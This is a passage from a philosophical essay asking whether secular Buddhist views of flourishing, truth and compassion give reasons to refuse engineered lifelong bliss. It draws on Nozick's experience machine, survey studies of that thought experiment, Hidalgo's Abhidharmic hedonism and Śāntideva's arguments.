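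That is a sensible retreat, but it means the woman can't reject the device by appealing to a goal that every Buddhist shares. She can still adopt Flanagan's ideal, but another naturalized Buddhist might care only about how much suffering there is and judge the device by that.

### A wider window

Goodman distinguishes two kinds of happiness instead of choosing between pleasure and virtue. One is flourishing in Flanagan's sense, which requires the Buddhist virtues. The other is *attitudinal pleasure*, an attitude of acceptance towards whatever one is experiencing.

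Goodman explains the second kind with a simple model. Each person has an "acceptance window", the range of conditions they are willing to accept, and suffers when conditions fall outside it. Suppose a man can sleep only in a silent room. He can move to the countryside, which brings his conditions inside the window, or he can come to accept noise, which widens the window. Goodman thinks Buddhist practice works mainly by widening the window. Completely overcoming attraction and aversion would mean widening it until it included every possible experience.

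Ordinary stimulation brings the user's circumstances inside her window of acceptable conditions only temporarily. Permanent stimulation keeps them there, but her window is narrow because she couldn't accept losing the bliss. Craving-free stimulation removes aversion, so it seems to widen the window to include all conditions. By this measure, it does what Goodman takes awakening to do.

Goodman gives a reason for widening the window that doesn't depend on already loving virtue. A person with a wide window stays contented in more situations, which almost everybody wants and psychologists might one day measure. This gives Goodman a better answer than Flanagan has to the charge of circularity, at least against permanent stimulation. But the same reason also supports craving-free stimulation if the effect is robust, and Goodman notes that the exclusion thesis doesn't apply so easily to attitudinal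 pleasure.

He could still appeal to the other kind of happiness, since the user may have a wide window and no virtues. But he admits that some people will find this kind unappealing because it requires virtue. His deeper justification for virtue is the welfare of all sentient beings, which is an independent reason but concerns what the user owes to others more than what is good for her.

He also complains that Flanagan leaves out awakening. Goodman pictures an awakened person as something like an athlete in a flow state, who responds to each situation skilfully and without any sense of a self separate from it. The third device, by removing craving, might produce that kind of person or only a placid one, and Goodman would need evidence of which before accepting it.

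### Keeping human life human

In *Buddhism and Human Flourishing*, Seth Zuihō Segall proposes a modern Buddhist ethics in roughly Aristotelian terms. Segall and Lele (2020), who reviewed the book, both agree with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, against Śāntideva, that people should not try to transcend the basic conditions of being human.

This gives them an objection to craving-free stimulation. If needing other people and minding when they are hurt are among those conditions, then someone who can't be distressed has lost part of her humanity. Unlike Flanagan's objection, this one applies even if the user stays busy and kind. But it also applies to Śāntideva's ideal. The traditional objection was that engineered bliss falls short of liberation, whereas on this view the problem is that the device resembles liberation too closely. Lele says that a Buddhist can't assume without argument that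 Nussbaum is right, because if she is, Śāntideva is wrong.

Lele draws some of his support from how Buddhists live. The anthropologist Melford Spiro distinguished "nibbanic" Buddhism, which aims at liberation, from "kammatic" Buddhism, which aims at the good results of good deeds. Lele points out that many Buddhists have treated the single-minded pursuit of liberation as the ideal but lived quite differently, and he thinks they were at least partly right to do so. Their behaviour is some evidence that they valued more than liberation. It is weaker evidence that they would, or should, have preferred their families and work to lifelong bliss, since they never had that choice.

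Lele also keeps a version of kamma, which for him means that good actions and good character typically improve a person's own well-being. In his 2020 exchange with Thompson, this became the main example of how modern Buddhists change inherited ideas. Thompson argued that people developed the idea of karma to explain why bad things happen to good people, and that the explanation depended on rebirth. Without rebirth, he said, it isn't obvious that being good typically makes a person better off, particularly if being better off mostly means being happy, so people need other reasons to be good.

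Lele replied that the essential part of a Buddhist idea is how Buddhist philosophers use it, and that the idea of karma began before Buddhism. Śāntideva writes much more about the future results of present deeds than about the past causes of present misfortunes, and some of those results arrive in this life. Lele seems right about Śāntideva. But he concedes that the misfortunes of good people are a problem for karma without rebirth, which helps the engineer's case. If virtue is worth having because it usually improves a person's well-being, and well-being consists mostly of feeling good, a device that always works is a better choice. Lele has to reply that well-being includes worldly goods that no feeling can replace, which may be true, but the engineer can reasonably ask him to justify it.

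Thompson proposes understanding liberation as a radical change in how a person exists, which he connects with authenticity. He calls this change religious and transcendent, though not supernatural, and compares it to a conversion. He says it inevitably looks transcendent to anyone who hasn't gone through it. The engineer could say the same about craving-free stimulation, so being radical can't be what makes a change worth having.

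### Transcendence without the supernatural

Chien-Te Lin, a Buddhist scholar in Taiwan, thinks naturalists have given up too much. In *Could the Buddha Have Been a Naturalist?*, Lin (2019) proposes a broader naturalism with room for values and for human transcendence, by which he means moral and spiritual purification. On his account, bodhisattvas transcend worldly concerns while remaining in the world and working for it. Even rebirth can be understood this way, since the realms of rebirth correspond to states of mind, such as anger or a feeling of poverty, that people pass through every day.

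Lin doubts that anyone can deal with suffering adequately "in a mechanical way", because people create kamma through their intentions and end suffering by purifying those intentions and replacing ignorance with wisdom. A Buddhist could conclude that the device treats suffering without changing the intentions and ignorance that cause it. This describes permanent stimulation well, since the user feels wonderful but is still as greedy as before.

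Craving-free stimulation is harder for Lin to dismiss. He illustrates dependent arising, the Buddhist principle that things exist only through conditions, with a fire that needs heat, oxygen and fuel and goes out if any one of them is gone. An engineer who removes one of the conditions of craving ends it in the same way. Lin can reply that ignorance remains, but he would have to show that it harms the person being stimulated.

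His main argument against scientific naturalism is that science can't measure virtue, beauty or meaning, just as measuring the pigments in an oil painting doesn't capture its appeal. This is a fair warning against thinking that a brain scan could prove the device worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that purification is worth more than bliss. Lin's wider naturalism also doesn't restore everything the unconditioned supplied, because a purified mind may be admirable but still has causes and eventually ends.

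### Which devices each replacement rules out

Every replacement gives the woman some reason to refuse ordinary stimulation, and most give her a reason to refuse permanent stimulation. All but Segall and Lele reject craving-free stimulation only if it leaves something out, such as wisdom, friends or concern for other people. Segall and Lele object to it whatever the user does with her life, but they haven't yet shown why someone who doesn't already value a human life with its vulnerabilities should accept their objection.

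| Replacement | Ordinary stimulation | Permanent stimulation | Craving-free stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind free of ignorance, attachment and anger | Reject, because the user is attached | Reject, for the same reason | Reject only if ignorance remains and is bad for her |
| Batchelor's freedom from reactivity | Reject, because it feeds reactivity | Reject, because the user can't let go | Accept as relief from craving; reject as a whole way of life |
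| Flanagan's flourishing | Reject if it displaces worthy aims and relationships | Reject, because craving will probably displace them | Accept if she still lives wisely and well |
| Goodman's attitudinal pleasure | Reject, because the acceptance doesn't last | Reject only if the device might fail | Accept if the effect is robust |
| Segall's and Lele's human flourishing | Reject if it displaces other goods | Reject if it displaces other goods | Reject if it removes basic conditions of human life |
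| Lin's purification | Reject, because greed remains | Reject, because greed remains | Reject only if ignorance remains and is bad for her |

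## Is the remaining objection only a preference for authenticity?

Someone who turns down bliss because she wants to stay vulnerable, or to have real friends, may simply prefer an authentic life to a pleasant one. Philosophers usually test this suspicion with a thought experiment. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that gives people any experience they want while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Users choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while inside they believe the experiences are real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

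Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. We want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

Nozick then imagines machines that fill these gaps. A transformation machine would make its users brave or kind, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that its users would have produced themselves. He still finds the machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. He suggests that perhaps we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

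When Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, he insisted that connection to reality is not just something people happen to want. It is important "whether or not we desire it", he argued, and we desire it because it is important. He describes a man who is proud of his art and his family but whose critics, wife and children are all deceiving him. Few people would call that a wonderful life, however good it feels to him. If Nozick is right, people who prefer the machine are mistaken about what is valuable, and a Buddhist could tell the engineer so.

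None of the engineer's three devices is an experience machine, though. A woman on craving-free stimulation sees the actual world, and if she writes a novel, she has really written one. Nozick's reasons apply to her mainly because he also says, in 1989, that we want our emotions to fit the facts, and she would feel the same bliss at a funeral as at a wedding.

### What people refuse when they refuse the machine

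Most people say they wouldn't plug into Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't prove that reality is valuable, any more than the popularity of wealth proves that everyone ought to want it. At most, the value of reality is the best explanation of their refusal. A rival explanation is that they are attached to the lives they already have.

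In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested the rival explanation by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers used Nozick's original story and also asked what would be best for Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) varied what happens to the user's family and friends. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) made Boris's two possible lives equally pleasant.

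| Study | The choice | Who chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 21 of 24 |
| De Brigard | Stay, or wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | Half of 24 |
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's machine, or real life | 13 of 79 (16%) |
| Weijers, 2013 | The better life for Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 55% of 77 |
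| Weijers, 2018 | A machine for one user, or real life | 42% of 140 |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, when family and friends have all entered machines of their own | 68% of 101 |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of Nozick's machine, or real life | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill that gives the pleasure without the machine | 53% |
| Rowland | The better life for Boris, with equal pleasure in both | 8 of 81 (10%) |

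The prison result is unsurprising, since people may value reality and still not want to go to prison for it. The Monaco result is more of a problem for Nozick, because half the students preferred the life they knew to a real life that most people would envy. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds that people may also be averse to risk.

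These were small groups, and De Brigard never gave them Nozick's own story for comparison. Weijers's figures also suggest that status quo bias explains only part of the refusals. Support for reality fell by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the final story about Boris. Of these, 16 came from removing irrelevant details, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken attachment to one's own life, but the 16 points from removing irrelevant details have little to do with that attachment.

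Some people refused Nozick's experience machine for reasons he had asked them to ignore. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused it in Weijers's test had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. Others said they had responsibilities. When Guido Löhr tested professional philosophers, 46 per cent of those who chose reality had failed to imagine the story as told, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

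In the most revealing surveys, from 2018, Weijers asked people to say what would be best for themselves, setting aside the effects on anyone else. Acceptance rose by 26 points when the scenario had their family and friends already gone to machines of their own, so that participants would never meet them again whichever option they chose. Most participants then preferred a pleasant illusion, which suggests that much of what they valued in reality was the company of family and friends.

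Rowland's result shows that people still give reality some weight. When the two lives were equally pleasant, nine people in ten chose the real one for Boris. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Rowland thinks many people hold a mixed view on which contact with reality is good for us but pleasure is better. On that view, enough bliss would outweigh the loss of reality.

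A Buddhist has her own reason to be careful about citing these refusals in support of her objection. If people turn the machine down because they can't bear to leave the life they have, they show the kind of clinging she is trying to give up, so she can hardly treat their refusal as wisdom.

The pill is closer to craving-free stimulation than the tank is, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. About half of the participants would take it. In a 2021 study subtitled "Suicide or nirvana?", Inglis asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being on a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high and no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future to aim for. The first study asked about a personal choice and the second about everyone, and Inglis's participants may have pictured something boring or disgusting. Still, the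 gap suggests that people object less to artificial feelings than to losing everything else in life.

### Hidalgo's case for Buddhist hedonism

Surveys can't show that a Buddhist ought to care about authenticity. Hidalgo, in *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare*, argues that at least one kind of Buddhist ought not to. Followers of the Abhidharma, the early philosophy that analyses persons into momentary events, should be hedonists:

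1. Only simple, momentary events ultimately exist.
2. Something can be good in itself only if it ultimately exists.
3. So only simple events can be good in themselves.
4. The only simple events that could plausibly be good in themselves are pleasant feelings.
5. So only pleasant feelings are good in themselves.

Premise 1 is standard Abhidharma. Vasubandhu explains it with a pitcher. Once someone breaks the pitcher, the idea of a pitcher no longer applies to what is left, so "pitcher" was only a convenient way to think about the parts. A simple event, such as a moment of warmth or a particular patch of red, has no parts. According to Vasubandhu, the same is true of feeling.

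For premise 2, Hidalgo relies on the distinction between ultimate and conventional truth. That he owns a car is not ultimately true, but it is conventionally true, because talking about "my car" lets him get it fixed by a mechanic and drive to work. Listing the millions of momentary events where the car is parked would not get it fixed. He therefore counts a statement as conventionally true if accepting it reliably leads to successful practice, and a practice as successful only if it promotes well-being. But then nobody can use conventional truth to work out what well-being is, because they would already need to know that to tell which statements are conventionally true. To avoid this circularity, a theory of well-being has to be ultimately true, and the goods it names have to exist ultimately.

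This excludes most proposed goods. Friendship requires persons, and persons are composite. Knowledge and virtue are complex states. A satisfied desire involves a subject, a proposition and a relation between them. Goodman's attitudinal pleasure is also excluded, because it consists of an experience and an attitude towards it.

Pleasant feeling passes the test, and Hidalgo thinks it is obviously good. If an implanted device kept someone's feelings flat forever, that person would have lost something important even if they carried on with their work and raised their children as before. He finds no such value in bare perception, attention or volition. Volition coordinates the rest of the mind in pursuit of a goal, so its worth depends on the goal. He admits the argument isn't "watertight", since he hasn't ruled out every candidate.

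A critic might say that pleasure is worth more when it is part of something larger, like a truthful life or a life that gets better. Nozick, for example, thinks most of us would give up some happiness to have our lives improve over time instead of decline. Hidalgo replies that if wholes are unreal, no whole can have a value beyond the sum of its parts. In that case, the constant level of happiness in a lifetime on the device is not a defect.

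Hidalgo thinks ancient Buddhists' philosophy supports hedonism, whether or not they recognised this, though he doesn't claim they were hedonists. On his reading, their criticisms of pleasure were objections to the craving it usually causes. If he is right, they should have no objection to stimulation that causes no craving.

### Using no-self against Nozick

Hidalgo then defends the experience machine. He argues that two of Nozick's reasons for refusing to plug in rest on a false belief. We want to be real agents and to have good qualities because we think of ourselves as enduring selves who act and who own those qualities. Buddhists hold that there are no such selves, so nobody can satisfy these wishes. Hidalgo compares them to wanting the angles of a triangle to add up to 200 degrees. Since the wishes must fail both inside the machine and outside it, they give us no reason to prefer one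 to the other.

Someone could object that we are still agents in the conventional sense. Hidalgo answers that this only makes agency a useful fiction. People in the machine can also think of themselves as agents, but Nozick wanted them to actually be agents.

Hidalgo doubts that we have much contact with reality to lose. We believe that we live among lasting objects and people, and on the Abhidharma view we are wrong about nearly all of this. Somebody in the machine can discover the truth by introspection and argument, just as we can.

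### Where the argument fails

The argument for premise 2 depends on what "successful practice" means. In Siderits's example of the person who flosses to avoid a toothache, a belief succeeds when people who act on it get the result they wanted. The belief that evil spirits cause disease, Hidalgo's own example of a conventional falsehood, fails by this standard because patients treated on that basis don't recover. We can see that without a theory of well-being, so the circularity doesn't arise. Hidalgo also grants that Buddhists have offered other accounts of conventional truth, which he doesn't have the space to assess.

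His own account has an implausible consequence when he combines it with hedonism. Nozick's deceived husband gets pleasure every day from believing that his wife is faithful, and he will never find out that she isn't. If a statement is conventionally true when accepting it reliably promotes well-being, and well-being is pleasure, then the husband's belief seems to be conventionally true. Most people would take this as a reason to give up either this definition of conventional truth or hedonism.

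Even if the circle were real, it would show only that a theory of well-being can't be conventionally true. Perhaps no such theory is true at all. Well-being is what is good *for someone*, and in this ontology neither people nor their lifetimes ultimately exist. An Abhidharma philosopher can say that more pleasant events will occur if the woman accepts the device. But to say that *she* will be better off, he has to return to the conventional talk that Hidalgo wanted to avoid.

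Premise 4 has a gap as well. Abhidharma philosophers include non-delusion among the wholesome mental factors. Hidalgo answers that a factor can be wholesome merely because of what it leads to, as with fear of wrongdoing, which is useful but hardly good in itself. This is a fair point about fear, but it doesn't show that non-delusion is valuable only as a means. He excludes knowledge because it is complex, but the tradition itself lists non-delusion as a mental factor. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 could therefore still claim that a moment of clear seeing is good in itself. That claim would rest on intuition, as does Hidalgo's claim about pleasure.

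Other Buddhists, the Madhyamaka philosophers, reject the argument at the start because they deny that anything exists ultimately, including simple events. If they accepted premise 2, they would have to conclude that nothing is good in itself, neither friendship nor pleasure. They therefore have good reason to reject premise 2 and look for what is good among conventional things.

Naturalized Buddhists can't easily use the argument either. Flanagan holds that every mental state is a bodily state, and a moment of pleasure in the brain requires several hotspots to work together, so it looks composite by the pitcher test. Hidalgo could reply that the feeling itself is simple even if its causes are complicated. But that would commit him to experiences that are something more than brain activity, which is hard for a naturalist to accept. His argument works best for someone who accepts the whole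 Abhidharma picture, and few secular Buddhists do.

The no-self argument against Nozick is also weaker than it seems. Someone who wants her daughter's fever to go down doesn't have to believe that she or her daughter has an enduring self. A feverish child may get better outside the machine, but there is no child inside it. We can describe this difference even in terms of simple events, since painful events stop when the real child recovers, while the machine's simulated child never had any. Nozick's second reason, that we want to be a certain sort of person, also survives if people are real but soulless, as Flanagan thinks, because a soulless person can still be kind.

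### Could anyone gain insight in bliss?

Hidalgo claims that insight is as available inside the machine as outside, but that depends on the kind of machine. Crisp distinguishes two kinds in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*. Nozick's plays back experiences, so a user has no real choices, relationships or deep understanding. In the other, many people share a virtual world where they plan, decide and take risks. Crisp thinks that someone who climbs a virtual Kilimanjaro there has really achieved something, and that they can also understand mathematics, which is the same in every world.

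In the shared world, Hidalgo seems to be right. A user could watch her experiences come and go and work out that none of them belongs to a lasting self. It wouldn't matter that the mountain was virtual. But in Nozick's machine she would only have the experience of reaching an insight. Somebody would have chosen that experience from a library, and she would have it whether or not the insight was true. She would also falsely believe that she isn't in a tank.

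The difficulty with craving-free stimulation is that nobody knows how well a person reflects when she feels wonderful all the time, even if her surroundings are real and she is free to think. The behaviour of patients who had electrodes in their brains is little help as evidence, because it seems to have come from strong wanting, which this device removes.

There is some reason for doubt. People often start to question things because something hurts. The prince in Aśvaghoṣa's poem wanted to leave home after realising that he would grow old and die. A user could know the same facts but might never be troubled enough to think them through. She would also lose some evidence of impermanence. Buddhist meditators study it partly by noticing that pleasant feelings give way to painful ones, and her pleasant feelings never would.

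Hidalgo quotes a discourse, the *Mahāsaccaka Sutta*, in which the Buddha describes a person with a well-developed mind, who doesn't lust after pleasure when it comes and doesn't weep and beat his breast when it stops and pain comes. The user of the device might meet the first condition every day without ever being tested on the second.

On the other hand, the Buddha recommends meditative absorption, which is intensely pleasant, as part of the path to wisdom. This suggests that intense pleasure doesn't in itself prevent clear thinking. But a meditator, unlike the user, can come out of the pleasant state and look back on it. Researchers could test whether people whose mood they have raised for weeks, without increasing their cravings, become worse at noticing unwelcome facts. Until someone does, it is an open question whether lifelong bliss is compatible with clear thinking.

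### Authenticity without a self

A secular Buddhist who wants to borrow Nozick's objection has to explain what authenticity is. It often means being true to oneself, but she doesn't believe in the kind of self this requires. Defining it as being true to the person she is, with her particular history and values, doesn't help much, because the purpose of her practice is to change what she cares about. After twenty years of it, she may have little in common with the person she was when she began. So if she refuses the device because it would change her character, she has the same reason to stop meditating.

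The Buddhist objector might reply that the change has to come about through her own effort and understanding. Perhaps it does, but she would then have to explain what is good about effort that has no further result. Saying that the change would be more truly hers fits badly with the doctrine of no-self.

She could instead give up authenticity and care only about how experience feels and whether it involves craving. She would then have no objection to craving-free stimulation, or even to the tank if it also removes craving. Hidalgo would accept this, but most secular Buddhists presumably wouldn't, given how many people refuse the tank for reasons unrelated to Buddhism.

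A better option is to keep only Nozick's third reason, contact with reality, because a belief can match the world even if no enduring self holds it. Buddhists also have their own reasons for caring whether beliefs match the world.

### Seeing things as they are

Amod Lele calls the need to see things *yathābhūtam*, just as they are, a core tenet of Buddhism. In *A Buddhist argument against rebirth* (2019), he uses this tenet to criticise the traditional doctrine of rebirth. He argues that people come to believe in an afterlife because they are so attached to themselves that they can't imagine their own non-existence. He thinks the evidence linking the mind to the brain makes rebirth very unlikely, so belief in it is an illusion, and one that supports the clinging to self that the Buddha warned against most. Lele isn't sure he agrees with all of this, but he finds it plausible. He describes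 the dread people feel at the thought of their own non-existence as "a healthy spiritual practice", because it shows them how hopeless the attachment is.

The argument is that we should reject an illusion both because it is false and because it feeds clinging. If there is rebirth, the two reasons apply together, so Lele doesn't have to say which matters more. With the engineer's devices, one can apply without the other.

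Suppose first that truth matters as a means to ending suffering. On the traditional account, craving comes from ignorance, so people need to see clearly to stop suffering. This is a good reason to refuse permanent stimulation, because the user still craves and may be too absorbed in her bliss to find out why. The reason is also principled, since it gives people who don't care about truth a reason to care. It covers most of what is wrong with the experience machine for someone who enters it with her cravings intact.

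But if knowing the truth is only a means of ending craving, it is no longer needed once a device has ended craving. Similarly, someone vaccinated against an infection doesn't need to know how to avoid it. At most, insight would be a backup in case the device failed. The woman can't appeal to the ignorance that remains, because on this view ignorance is bad only because of what it causes.

Suppose that truth also matters for its own sake. Many secular Buddhists already act as if it does. Rebirth can be a comforting belief, and those who rejected it because it is false have put truth ahead of comfort at least once. It would be inconsistent of them to enter a machine that surrounded them with comfortable falsehoods. Secular Buddhists such as Batchelor, who would rather ask whether a teaching works than whether it is true, can't use this argument so easily. It also won't persuade someone who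 has never cared about truth apart from its uses. But it is more than a matter of taste, because it appeals to a standard that the objector applies elsewhere, even when the result is unwelcome.

This standard gives little reason to object to craving-free stimulation, though, because the device doesn't make its user believe anything false. Her bliss isn't false even when her daughter is ill, since a feeling in the Buddhist sense is only a tone and makes no claim about the world. She would be mistaken only if she also believed that her daughter was fine. A more modest objection is that feelings normally carry information, as when the Buddha's foot hurt because it had a splinter in it. Someone whose feelings never vary has to learn about splinters, and about other people's distress, by other means. This is a real loss of contact with the world, but if information is all that matters, a good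 alarm would make up for much of it.

The loss would be greater if constant bliss made her stop looking. Someone who valued truth for itself would then have a principled reason to refuse even the third device, but would still have to show that the reason was strong enough. In the comments under Crisp's post, a reader asks what kind of knowledge is worth enough in itself to outweigh a severe migraine, and can't think of any. That may underrate knowledge, since people put up with a good deal of discomfort to learn things, and not always because the knowledge is useful. But the woman would be refusing decades of bliss to avoid becoming somewhat less curious. If Rowland's mixed view is right, and truth counts but pleasure counts for more, she should accept.

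So the Buddhist objection is not only a preference for authenticity. A secular Buddhist can object to a device that leaves craving in place or deceives its user, on grounds that don't depend on her tastes or on a self. But if she objects to craving-free stimulation merely because it is artificial, or because the bliss isn't really hers, she is expressing a preference that her philosophy gives her reason to distrust. Concern for truth gives her a better objection only if lifelong bliss would make her see the world less clearly, and even then it may not outweigh what the device offers her.

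## Does compassion rule out a life of engineered bliss?

The woman has mostly asked what the device would do for her. But other people are ill, hungry or frightened, and if she withdraws into bliss, some of them will suffer when she could have helped. This is an objection to withdrawing even if her own state is perfect.

It is also a principled objection. It doesn't depend on rebirth, because the people she could help are suffering now. Nor does it depend on an unconditioned nibbāna, because she is comparing the bliss with useful work. Someone who finds bliss extremely appealing can still accept the objection. It applies to all three devices, including craving-free stimulation, as long as the user withdraws. It would not apply if she kept visiting the sick while the current was on.

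### A bodhisattva with one life

The Buddhist source of the objection is the Mahāyāna ideal of the bodhisattva. Harris (2015) explains in *Demandingness, Well-Being and the Bodhisattva Path* that early Buddhists recognised two goals. An arahant ends her own craving and ignorance, and is not reborn when she dies. A bodhisattva puts off that release and takes countless further births to become a Buddha, who can help others most effectively. On the way, bodhisattvas give up their limbs and their lives, and pray to be reborn in the Avīci hell, where fires burn people for billions of years, so they can save the beings there. Most Mahāyāna writers treated this path as better but optional, but Śāntideva, who probably lived in the eighth century, argued in his *Bodhicaryāvatāra* that we ought to take it.

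Someone who would postpone nibbāna for the sake of others can hardly approve of retreating into a bliss machine. But much of this bodhisattva ideal disappears if there is only one life. Nobody can postpone a final release that comes to everyone at death, or has time to become a Buddha or free all beings. Some of Śāntideva's arguments also fail. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Harris's *Buddhist Ethics and the Bodhisattva Path* quotes Harris's remark that Śāntideva repeatedly takes important premises from kamma and its results in future lives.

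The remaining aim is to relieve suffering impartially for as long as one lives. In one respect, this smaller ideal gives a stronger reason against using the device. A traditional bodhisattva who spent one life in bliss could help the same beings in the next, but the woman could never make up for the lost time, and the people she neglected would have no later life that might go better.

### Suffering without an owner

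Śāntideva's eighth chapter, which Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) translate and discuss in *The Śāntideva Passage*, gives several reasons why she should be impartial. In verses 94 to 96 he asks what is so special about me that I protect myself from suffering and not others, when they dislike it as much as I do. This resembles an argument against discrimination, since anyone who treats two people differently should be able to name a relevant difference between them. The argument uses neither rebirth nor no-self. But as Priest and colleagues point out, an egoist can answer that she protects herself from her own suffering "because it is mine".

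Śāntideva replies in verses 97 and 98 that people already protect a future body whose pain doesn't hurt them now. They prepare for their next life, although the being who is born then is not the one who died. If it makes sense to look after that being, it also makes sense to look after a neighbour. A secular Buddhist can apply the same argument to her eighty-year-old self, but it is less convincing because she will share many memories and habits with that self, and far fewer, if any, with someone born after her death.

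The best-known argument comes in verses 101 to 103. A person is a series and a collection, like an army, and Śāntideva says such things are unreal. So "the one for whom there is suffering does not exist", and suffering has no owner. If we should remove any of it, we should remove all of it, and everyone agrees that we should remove some. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, sets out a version by the philosopher Mark Siderits, which goes roughly as follows:

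1. Persons do not ultimately exist.
2. Pain does ultimately exist.
3. So pain exists without belonging to anyone.
4. Pain is bad, and we should therefore remove it.
5. The idea of a person is only a useful fiction for reducing pain, so it gives nobody a reason to put their own pain first.
6. So we should remove as much pain as we can, whoever it seems to belong to.

As in the flossing example, the fiction usually does reduce pain overall. When it doesn't, Siderits thinks we should stop favouring ourselves.

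Premise 2 is an odd one for Śāntideva to use, since as a Madhyamaka philosopher he should have rejected it. Harris thinks Śāntideva borrowed the Abhidharma view to persuade Buddhists who held it. But few secular Buddhists hold that view, and Flanagan would reject premise 1 as well.

These verses may never have been meant as a proof. Priest and colleagues report that the oldest known version of the poem is much shorter, and that the verses on ownerless suffering seem to come from a later editor. The older version encourages readers to identify with others, as if all beings were parts of one body. Some scholars read the whole passage as a meditation exercise that makes people kinder by giving them something to imagine. Priest and colleagues think this reading has much in its favour, but they note that meditators also contemplate arguments, and that an important Indian commentator treated the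 verses as an argument. If the passage is only an exercise, the practice doesn't depend on the argument succeeding, but the woman still has no reason to offer someone who hasn't done the exercise.

### Why not indifference, or pleasure?

The standard criticism is that no-self might equally support not caring about anyone. Harris presents it as a dilemma. If a person's present and future selves are linked closely enough to give her reason to protect her future self, she also has reason to put that self ahead of other people. But if the link is a mere fiction, she may have no reason to care about anyone's future, including her own.

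Śāntideva answers that everybody agrees suffering is bad. Harris replies that most people also agree it is acceptable to give your own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses no-self to discredit this second belief but not the first, although people may hold both because they think suffering happens to lasting persons. To test this, Harris imagines a world where suffering exists only in mental flashes unconnected to anything before or after. He has no intuition about whether anybody ought to remove that suffering.

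I find this persuasive as a criticism of the argument, but indifference doesn't help the engineer. If the woman has no reason to care about her future self, she has no reason to arrange decades of bliss for it. To recommend the device, the engineer has to say that her future matters to her because of its links with her present. That gives her a reason to favour herself to some extent, but it doesn't show that she may ignore everyone else.

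Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, goes further than Harris. He claims that the argument works only if Śāntideva denies that persons exist even in the everyday sense, which would leave nobody to follow the bodhisattva path or benefit from it. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, reports that Williams concedes Śāntideva could have avoided this by accepting persons as a conventional truth. Harris thinks Śāntideva did accept them, since he addresses people throughout the poem and tells them how to live.

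Flanagan has a related doubt. According to Anthony Campbell's review of *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, Flanagan agrees that there is no permanent self but can't see why this should necessarily lead to virtue rather than simple hedonism, and says that this would worry him if he were a Buddhist. Hidalgo, who uses no-self to defend the experience machine, would presumably welcome this doubt.

Flanagan is right that the step to virtue needs another premise, but so does the step to *selfish* hedonism. If pleasure is good and pain is bad no matter whose they are, a hedonist has as much reason to relieve a stranger's migraine as her own. She would approve of bliss for everyone but might disapprove of someone who took it for herself and left others in pain.

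In a later paper, *Altruism in the charnel ground*, Harris (2018) considers an objection that the philosopher Susan Wolf made to Derek Parfit, who also denied that there is any deep fact about personal identity. Wolf argued that nothing follows from this about how we should live. Harris thinks her objection applies to Śāntideva too, but that Buddhists can answer it with their claims about impermanence and the dissatisfactions of ordinary life. If ordinary life has little to offer, there may be less reason to cling to one's own share of it. But this answer relies on the flaws of ordinary life, and the engineer is offering the woman a different kind of life.

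But she doesn't need Śāntideva's proof. Harris describes a *principle of moderate benevolence*, which most people already accept: we ought to remove suffering, no matter whose it is, provided that this isn't too demanding. A Buddhist who believes this can object to anyone who withdraws into bliss and does nothing for others. Christians and utilitarians can make the same objection, but that doesn't weaken it.

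### One person takes the device

In the first test case, only the woman takes the device. Her sister is ill, the local hospital is short of nurses, and the woman could help both. If she lies in bed enjoying the current instead, they are worse off. The objection clearly applies, even if she has no craving and has never been more at peace.

The engineer may reply that refusing the device is too much to ask of the person offered it. Most people don't think they must give up every holiday for the sake of strangers, and decades of bliss are far more to give up. Śāntideva would reject this reply, since he wants her to count her own happiness no more than anyone else's. If she relies only on moderate benevolence, she has to take it seriously. Moderate benevolence may still require her to help others for some years before she accepts, or to use the device only at weekends, but it may not require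 her to refuse it at eighty, when she has done her share.

Harris describes how a bodhisattva makes such demands easier to meet. She trains herself to enjoy giving and to replace selfish desires with a desire for others' welfare, so that she gives up less by helping them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits Harris with showing that, for Śāntideva, universal kindness is not self-sacrifice. This training may be enough to make up for missed holidays, but it is less likely to make up for the bliss of the device unless the woman also cares less about bliss than she used to.

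The objection also depends on how we compare pleasure with pain. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, imagines a genie that offers to increase his pleasure enormously if somebody else's suffering also increases, by a smaller but still terrible amount. In an interview in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), he says that a classical utilitarian must accept, because the added pleasure is greater than the added suffering, but that accepting would be obscene. If pleasure can outweigh pain like this, one woman's bliss might be worth more than all the suffering she could have relieved. The objection therefore assumes that relieving serious suffering normally comes before adding to the pleasure of someone who is already doing well. Many people believe this, and Buddhists have particularly good reason to, since their teaching starts from dukkha.

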